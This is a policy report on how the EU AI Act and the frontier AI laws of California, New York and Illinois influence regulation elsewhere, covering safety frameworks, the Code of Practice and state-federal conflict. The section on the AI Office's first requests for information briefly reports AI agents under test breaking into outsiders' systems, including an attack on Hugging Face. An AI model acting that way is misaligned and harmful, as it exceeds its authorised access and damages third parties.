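For software, Engler distinguished connected platforms from local systems. LinkedIn recommends job candidates using data from its whole network, so it would struggle to change its algorithms for Europe alone. A developer that builds separate hiring tools for different employers and languages could follow the EU's rules only in its European tools. Engler argued that code is far more flexible than a factory, which saves money by making everything on one conveyor belt.

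A frontier AI company's customers in every country share its core model, much as LinkedIn's users share its network, but the filters and applications around the model are easier to vary from country to country. Engler's argument therefore suggests that EU rules will spread when they change the core model, and much less when they change what a company builds around it.

The forecasts differed most clearly on chatbot labels. Engler expected websites to show them to everyone because adding a label is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that showing labels only to Europeans is also easy, so companies would show them elsewhere only if customers there saw them as a sign of honesty. The later evidence on cookie banners supports their caution, although a label burdens a website much less than a request for consent does.

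*Brussels effect or experimentalism*, an academic article written after the Act's adoption, is closer to Engler's view. It argues that the idea of a Brussels Effect may overstate the Act's global impact, but that it is too early to measure that impact.

### Products that arrive late or not at all

Siegmann and Anderljung also predicted that some developers would launch their products elsewhere first, and some have. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11% arrived late in the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% in Britain (Figueiredo 2026).

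The Croatian news article *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om* (tportal) reports that regulation was the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus, for example, reached the EU 71 days late. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. Models that handle images, audio or video faced bigger obstacles than those that handle only text.

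The GDPR was mainly responsible for the delays. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any models, although Euronews (2026) reports that companies sometimes cite the Act when they hold back a product. The GovAI study ended before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so it can't show how developers will respond to them.

The comparison with Britain suggests that strictness isn't the only problem. British data protection law is very similar to the EU's, but GovAI's researchers thought EU regulators enforced their law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Companies can also be unsure which regulator is in charge. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data. According to ActuIA, a court in Rome overturned the fine in early 2026 because responsibility for the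 company had passed to Ireland's regulator.

A company can also withhold one feature while it keeps selling everything else. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would leave Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, out of that year's iPhone and iPad software in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology companies. Apple said the European Commission's reading of the law would force it to give rival assistants access to users' private data without proper protection, according to Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*. It still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and Apple Watches.

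Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a way to comply, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*.

PhoneArena reports that Europe provides nearly 27% of Apple's sales, but most of those sales aren't at risk if Europeans keep buying iPhones without the new Siri. A large market therefore gives a regulator less power over a single feature than over a whole product. An AI developer may likewise keep most of its EU sales if it continues to sell last year's model there while offering the newest one elsewhere.

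### Threats to leave and training abroad

Companies have also threatened to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said that it had no plans to leave. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI continued to operate in the EU.

In California the warnings were about people and companies moving away. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener that his AI safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that moving wouldn't help a company avoid the bill, because it covered developers doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly criticising it for singling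 out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. The warnings may have helped to defeat SB 1047, but a year later Newsom signed a different law on frontier AI.

Martens told udn that some leading European start-ups keep their headquarters in Europe but train their models in the United States. One reason was uncertainty about EU rules, including copyright. Another was Europe's shortage of data centres, which could have sent the start-ups to America even if the rules had been clear. Martens named no companies in the report and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence that regulation drives training away.

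Training abroad also does little to help a company avoid the AI Act, since a French start-up that trains its model in Texas still has to comply if it sells the model in Paris. Mario Mariniello, also of Bruegel, expects companies to adapt their core models to EU rules because none will want to give up such a large market.

### Models that stay inside a company

A rule that depends on sales may miss a model that a company keeps for itself. The AI Act's preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could use its most capable model internally to do research or write software, and sell only weaker ones. The unsold model might still be dangerous, for instance if someone stole it.

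A law could instead apply when a company trains a model or starts using it internally. California's law covers some risks from internal use. But a government can regulate these activities only if it has jurisdiction over the developer, usually because the developer works or does business in its territory. If the rules are burdensome enough, developers may move. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that research would probably leave the EU if the AI Act regulated it directly.

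### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. If such a developer has no revenue or office in the EU, it loses nothing by ignoring EU rules, and the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine. Regulators could still act against European companies that build the model into their products, but would find it much harder to stop individuals from running it on their own computers.

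A developer that does want European business can't easily confine a published model file to one part of the world, so if it changes a model to comply with EU law, everybody will probably get the changed version. However, the download doesn't include filters that run on the developer's own servers, and users can retrain the model to remove some of its safeguards.

The developer can also refuse Europeans permission to use the model. ActuIA reports that Meta suspended the European launch of its multimodal Llama 3 models, which handle images as well as text, because of the Digital Markets Act, the GDPR and the AI Act. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 denied people living in the EU and companies based there the right to use these models. A licence can keep a law-abiding company from using a model, but it doesn't physically prevent anyone from downloading a copy.

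### Certifying countries

An international agreement could cover internal models and free downloads by requiring each country to regulate its own developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A later presentation, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024), lists a possible race to the bottom among the reasons AI needs international rules.

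The system would work in four steps:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for non-military AI.
2. Each country puts them into its own law. It might require a licence to develop any model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and license large data centres too.
3. The organisation checks each country's laws and whether the country enforces them. It could also monitor companies for governments that can't afford a regulator of their own.
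4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They could also stop selling them advanced chips.

A United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. A similar system for frontier AI would give AI companies a reason to want stricter rules at home, as the EU's adequacy decisions do for companies in data protection.

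An import ban also hurts the country that imposes it, because its businesses lose suppliers. Each country would therefore prefer to let others enforce the ban. Trager and colleagues suggest making the ban a condition of certification, so that a country that stopped enforcing it would risk losing access to the other members' markets.

The main difficulty is getting the most powerful countries to agree. They share an interest in safe air travel and in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, but their interests in AI differ more. Some may want to use inspections to learn about rivals' technology. The proposal reduces this risk by leaving each country's own regulator to deal with its companies, while the international organisation mostly examines the regulator.

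Enforcement would be difficult even with an agreement, because software can cross a border unnoticed, whereas an aircraft needs permission to land. If a major market left, other countries might stop enforcing the bans too, and the system could collapse. Trager and colleagues suggest that the system may have to start with a small group of countries and expand later. A small group would find it easier to agree, but developers elsewhere would lose less by staying out of its markets.

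## The EU AI Act's influence outside Europe

No international body certifies countries' AI rules, so the EU's AI Act reaches foreign developers mainly through their business in Europe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act. But leading developers already followed many of the practices in the code, so it is hard to tell how much the Act has changed what they do for customers outside Europe.

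### Duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission generally counts an AI model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A company that puts such a model on the EU market has four duties:

- Keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see.
- Give businesses that build on the model the information they need.
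- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The Commission can add other models to this group, according to a copy of its guidelines on PPC Land's website (2025). Developers of these models, including open-source developers, must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

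### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, details how developers can meet them. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk.

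Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. For companies that sign, the European Commission mostly checks whether they are following the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way, which may still involve comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

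The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code holds back innovation and that Europe has taken the wrong approach to AI. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

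Signatories can withdraw at any time. Eight small organisations on an earlier version of the European Commission's list are missing from the current one, but all the large developers are still there.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The separate AI part of the Digital Omnibus package became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses but not the duties for general-purpose models. The table draws on Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and, for older models, on Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

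| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| **2 August 2025** | Duties begin for general-purpose models |
| **2 August 2026** | The Commission can fine the providers of these models, and chatbots must identify themselves |
| **2 December 2026** | Bans begin on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent |
| **2 August 2027** | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
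| **2 December 2027** | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education |
| **2 August 2028** | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys |

The high-risk rules had been due in August 2026 and August 2027. Legislators put them off partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The same regulation strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office can now inspect companies and impose recurring penalties, and it alone supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

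### The first requests for information

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers, describes the Commission's earlier approach as very cooperative.

The European Commission requested information from more than 30 companies, which it didn't name, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety and security, including independent testing and monitoring after release. The second alone went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their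 training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The requests followed several incidents in which AI models under test got into outsiders' computer systems. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

A request for information is a preliminary step that may never lead to a formal investigation. But the Commission can fine a company for ignoring one or giving misleading answers. It can also test the company's model and order changes.

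### Safety frameworks before and after the Code

If the Act has a de facto effect on frontier AI, it should show up in developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they test and control their most capable models. The Code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to have such a framework.

Several developers had voluntarily published frameworks since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both present the Code as building on their existing practices. Anthropic says the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) cites a framework in place since 2023 and years of testing before release. The dates support the companies' accounts, though companies like to appear ahead of the law. The Code seems to have taken much of its approach from the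 developers it regulates.

Frameworks became more common while the EU was preparing its rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Several developers also added sections on harmful manipulation or on AI that escapes human control, both of which the Code lists as risks.

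The timing doesn't show that the Code caused this. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) recounts that twelve developers published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, so there was international pressure before the Code existed. The dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) don't separate signatories from non-signatories either. Google released a new version of its framework two months after the Code came out, while Meta, which refused to sign, released one four days after.

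Better evidence comes from documents that companies wrote for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the EU's Code and California's law on frontier AI. It covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its main framework a year earlier. California's law doesn't list manipulation among its catastrophic risks, so OpenAI probably included it because of the EU's Code. If the Code also leads OpenAI to test its models for manipulation, people outside Europe benefit too, since they use the same models.

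But OpenAI kept its older framework as the foundation of its approach, and the new document applies only the parts that the laws require. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Writing a second document is much cheaper than training a second model, and it lets a company satisfy regulators while keeping control of its main policy.

California may deserve more credit than the EU for making AI developers' safety frameworks public. Under the EU's Code, developers give their frameworks to the AI Office, while California requires large developers to publish theirs, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

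### Whether commitments got stronger

Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' accounts of their revisions omitted 30% of the material changes and mentioned another 34% only vaguely. Weakened commitments were more likely than strengthened ones to go unannounced.

The method may make the frameworks look somewhat worse than they are, because Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if a revision strengthened it in one respect and weakened it in another. An AI system did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Zhu also didn't test whether the Code affected the revisions, so the frameworks might have weakened even more without it.

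Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that EU law is steadily raising developers' voluntary commitments. The Act may matter more as a safeguard against further weakening. A developer whose own policy no longer promises to test for biological risks must still assess them if it sells a systemic-risk model in Europe.

The Code doesn't seem to have made its signatories much more open than other developers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories scored much higher for documenting how to use and deploy a model (63.0% against 46.8%), but lower on training data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on computing and energy (5.6% against 16.7%). This is partly because more of the other developers publish their models' weights, which requires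 them to document more. Even so, signing the Code evidently didn't lead companies to reveal much about their training.

AI developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data even where the Act requires it. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that several major developers' disclosures were still vague. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* explains that copyright holders, privacy regulators and researchers, including those outside Europe, can't check what went into a model without these summaries. Poor compliance in Europe therefore also deprives people elsewhere of this information.

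### Companies that cite the Act

A Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels Effect.

Only 13% of the companies had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, mentioned the Act. Roughly 96 of the companies that mentioned it were based outside the EU, which is 3% of the whole sample.

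Hajdari says these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but it also applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. The study found that the American companies citing the Act were mainly technology and healthcare firms with a significant presence in the EU, so many of them may simply be obeying a law that applies to them. Citing the Act in a policy document doesn't show whether they also follow it when they serve Americans. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, welcomes the findings but cautions that "influence is not the same as impact".

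### AI laws in other countries

Several countries have passed or drafted general AI laws since the EU began work on its own. The table compares four of them with the Act. For Brazil, it uses the version that the Senate passed and sent to the lower house.

| | Similar to the AI Act | Different from the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** (in force January 2026) | Extra duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring and health, labels for AI-generated content, and safety duties for models above a computation threshold | No list of banned uses, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) |
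| **Japan** (passed May 2025) | Very little | No risk categories and no fines; companies are expected to cooperate with the government |
| **Vietnam** (passed December 2025) | Sorts AI systems by risk and requires checks on high-risk ones | Combines the rules with state support for the industry, including a national AI fund |
| **Brazil** (Senate bill, December 2024) | Bans some uses, regulates high-risk ones and adds duties for general-purpose models | Gives people rights to contest AI decisions and have a human review them, and pays copyright holders when developers train on their work |

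South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil all regulate AI according to the risk of its use, as the EU does. This shared structure is the best evidence of a de jure effect, though a legislature could also arrive at it independently. Greenleaf says Chile also emulated the Act to a significant extent.

Countries outside Europe have copied the EU AI Act selectively. South Korea adopted a version of its structure but almost none of its penalties. A company with €1 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €30 million for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models, well over a thousand times South Korea's maximum. South Korea's training-compute threshold for safety duties is also ten times the EU's and matches the one in American state laws. Japan had the Act's full text available and chose a much lighter approach.

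Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not provide for adequacy decisions for other countries. A Korean company gains no easier access to the EU market if South Korea passes a similar law, since its products have to meet the EU's requirements either way. Governments therefore have less reason to copy the parts they dislike.

### Spreading weak protection for rights

Countries that copy the Act could also copy its defects. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the Act to influence other countries but fear that this influence will undermine the values the EU hopes to promote.

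Their argument starts from the fact that the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it authority, and protecting fundamental rights isn't enough on its own to justify a law. Legislators therefore based the Act on the EU's power to create a single market, and modelled it on product-safety law. Under that model, a company checks that its AI system meets technical requirements before selling it, usually without an outside inspector.

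Product-safety law measures risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This suits a toaster that might catch fire, but Almada and Radu argue that it can miss harms to rights. Suppose a hiring tool is slightly biased against older applicants. The harm at any one employer may look minor, but if thousands of employers use the tool, older people could find it hard to get work anywhere. Private standards bodies turn the law's broad requirements into technical ones, with little public involvement.

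Countries that adopt the same template also adopt these weaknesses. Almada and Radu also criticise the EU for promoting the Act's approach in negotiations over an AI convention at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A treaty based directly on human rights might have covered what the Act leaves out.

Countries may be able to avoid this problem, as Brazil's bill borrows the EU's risk categories but adds rights of its own. The objection also applies less to the rules for frontier models, because those rules are mainly meant to prevent disasters such as biological attacks. It makes sense to ask how likely and how severe such disasters would be, even if nobody can estimate this well.

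### Learning from one another

*Brussels effect or experimentalism* offers a more cooperative account, in which no jurisdiction sets the global standard. Governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and copy what seems to work. Nobody yet knows which AI rules are best, and the AI Act mostly sets procedures, leaving much of the substance to be worked out later. Companies may also welcome some regulation, because customers won't buy AI they don't trust.

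This theory fits much of what has happened so far. The EU's Code drew on companies' own frameworks, and the Commission plans to review it at least every two years. South Korea combined European categories with an American threshold. But the theory allows for countries' rules to converge or to stay different, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it. Evidence that governments changed their rules after studying results abroad would support it more strongly, but the AI laws are too new to provide that evidence.

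### American pressure and the delay

The EU's influence also depends on whether it keeps its own rules in place. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* reports that wider American opposition to EU digital rules, along with complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. It also reports that China seemed less interested in working with other countries on regulation after the success of DeepSeek's AI model raised its confidence.

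The pressure had less effect on the Act's rules for frontier AI than on its other parts. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code anyway, and the Commission began enforcing the rules for their models on schedule. The legislators' main concession was to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Even Raposo (2026), who considers the Act excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

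The delay to the high-risk rules could reduce the Act's influence abroad. Companies have less reason to redesign hiring or credit-scoring tools for rules that don't yet apply to them, and governments thinking of copying the rules won't see how they work in practice until 2028.

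## State frontier AI laws and the federal response

While the EU was postponing parts of its AI Act, three American states passed laws on frontier AI. California acted in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws are milder than a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's is also milder than the version its legislature first passed. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress is debating whether a federal law should replace the state laws or set a minimum that states can exceed.

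### Two stricter bills

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million to train, as well as fine-tuned models that took at least 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut a model down completely, and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill also put duties on outside auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, which would have had to identify their customers. Even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought this too burdensome, according to experts who spoke to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals on frontier AI.

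After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned a report on what California should do instead. The report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency, whistleblower protection and testing by outside experts.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in the same month. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and to some cheaper models trained on a larger one's output. Developers had to write a safety protocol, review it every year and report incidents within 72 hours. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The most demanding provision prohibited the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025)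 explains. A developer that had completed all its paperwork could still have broken the law by releasing such a model.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a much lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

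Legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but they wanted to make the practice compulsory and more consistent. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information about each new model.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and limits, and the state can fine the company up to $1 million for each violation if it ignores them. The law doesn't set a level of risk above which a company can't release a model. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, while another promises only internal tests. If neither has outsiders test a new model, only the first has broken the law.

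New York and Illinois later adopted the same structure. The table compares the three laws. Its New York entries are based on the bill text (New York State Senate, 2026), and its Illinois entries on CSIS and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
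| **Developers with the most duties** | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| **Safety framework** | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ) |
| **Deadline if lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
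| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

CSIS gives Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, while Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* gives 72 hours. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

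### How far New York came down

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the amendment, which repealed the original text and replaced it with text very close to California's law.

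Even the introductions to the California and New York laws nearly match. California's legislators wrote that AI could bring advances in medicine, "wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". New York's legislators kept the reference to wildfires and changed "climate science" to "climate modeling".

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and replaced the training-cost test with California's revenue test. Under the June bill, a start-up that spends $200 million training a model but earns $50 million a year would have had to write a safety protocol, but now it has only the lighter duties. The final law has lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

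But some of the changes made New York's law stricter. It now covers the risk that a model escapes control, and it lowers the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 casualties to 50. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers at their expense. The office can write new rules, so reporting duties could grow without another vote in the legislature.

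Overall, the amendment weakened New York's bill. It removed the ban on unreasonable risk, which was the bill's only direct limit on what a company could release, and more paperwork doesn't replace that limit. New York's law still ended up somewhat stricter than California's on reporting, fines and supervision, but weaker on whistleblower protections.

### Illinois's audits

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois's yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. In California, by contrast, the attorney general might learn that a company hasn't followed its framework only from a whistleblower or after an accident.

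The audit makes the law easier to enforce but doesn't require safer models. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made ambitious promises and missed a few, so audits may encourage companies to promise less. Zhu's finding that developers had mostly weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks supports this concern. Illinois also imposes duties on auditors, who could face penalties, and CSIS warns that this might discourage independent researchers from doing audits.

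The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) included annual audits in February, seven months before California's SB 53 became law. Illinois therefore didn't invent the requirement to outdo California. California legislators added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition, but Illinois kept its audit provision.

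OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups objected to its liability rules and its possible effects on open-source work.

### Is there a "Sacramento Effect"?

The libertarian magazine Reason uses the term "Sacramento Effect" for strict rules from California's capital that in practice set policy for the whole country. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's amendment "a remarkably rapid example" of it, although the amendment is a de jure effect and Reason uses the term for a de facto one.

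The evidence for the de jure effect is very good. New York reused whole pages of California's SB 53, and Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds that those two laws share, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports.

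A de facto effect is harder to detect. A safety framework that a company publishes for California covers the same models that people in Ohio use. But the biggest developers had published frameworks before SB 53 required them, so we can't credit the law with all the protection they provide. Better evidence would be that companies strengthened their testing for everyone because of SB 53, but nobody seems to have measured this.

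California also has influence because of the companies it hosts. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), many of the world's most important AI companies are based there, which gives the state more power over them than any other government except the federal one. Northland, by contrast, could influence stove makers because it had many customers. A state that relies on hosting companies for its power has to worry that they will leave, though SB 53's definitions don't depend on where a developer has its headquarters.

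California raised the other states' standards only compared with having no law at all, so the word "effect" is also partly misleading. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which the governor replaced with a milder text modeled on California's.

### Why the state laws are so similar

Upward competition explains little of this. The leading AI developers all have to follow California's law, so extending it to New York gives none of them the advantage over rivals that Vogel's exporters gained. The revenue threshold exempts smaller rivals from most of the duties. There is also no good evidence of a race to the bottom, since Hochul cited the bill's lack of detail, not a fear of losing companies.

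The matching text is strong evidence of copying, and CSIS reports that lawmakers from different states coordinated their work. But copying doesn't explain why New York gave up a bill it had already passed.

Companies' preference for a single text better explains that choice. A developer that operates nationwide saves money if every state requires the same document, and it prefers requirements it already meets. Anthropic published a model transparency framework while states were debating their bills and offered it to legislators as a starting point. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards the final, less controversial version of SB 53. Most likely, companies' objections ruled out the strictest provisions, and legislators then copied the resulting text.

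CSIS also concludes that the strictest proposals failed while those close to industry practice became law. All nine sets of rules it compared include a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and some public disclosure. None of the newer state bills includes SB 1047's full shutdown requirement.

The pattern is real, but it rests on very few cases. Only six of the nine are state bills, and two of those, from Michigan and Massachusetts, were still pending when CSIS wrote. Legislatures had passed both of the strict bills that failed, but one state's governor vetoed its bill and the other's insisted on a rewrite. The pattern may therefore reflect the caution of two governors as much as a general limit on what states will accept. Illinois is a partial exception, because its governor signed a law requiring audits, which New York and California had rejected.

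### Europe's part

The EU's Code of Practice and the state laws both rely on safety frameworks, but CSIS doubts that the Brussels Effect explains the resemblance. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the EU's negotiators also used as a benchmark. California's legislature passed SB 1047, with its mandatory safety plan, before experts had written the Code.

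Some of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led the Code's work on reducing risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead the Code's work on transparency and co-wrote the report Newsom commissioned. The same few companies also advised lawmakers in both places. CSIS calls the result "coevolution", meaning that the rules developed together.

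The differences support this view, since legislators working mainly from the Code would probably have kept more of its distinctive features. The states left out its rules on large-scale manipulation and set a training-compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. In May 2026, only three models were above the states' threshold and about fifteen were between the two, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS. Developers may have trained others without disclosing how much computation they used.

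The Code may still have made SB 53 easier to pass. Most leading developers had signed the Code before Newsom signed the bill, so they were already preparing similar documents for Europe.

### Pressure from Washington

Congress could override all these laws, and some of its members have been trying to since 2025. A budget bill that year included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt to add a ban on such laws to the annual defence bill also failed.

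President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out days after Trump signed his order on state AI laws. The administration has to persuade Congress to pass a statute, win in court, or pressure the state into changing its own law. The order didn't stop New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

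In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which used California's thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The bill also required child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

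*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill then died in the state Senate, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it. The White House's opposition doesn't seem to have hurt him with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

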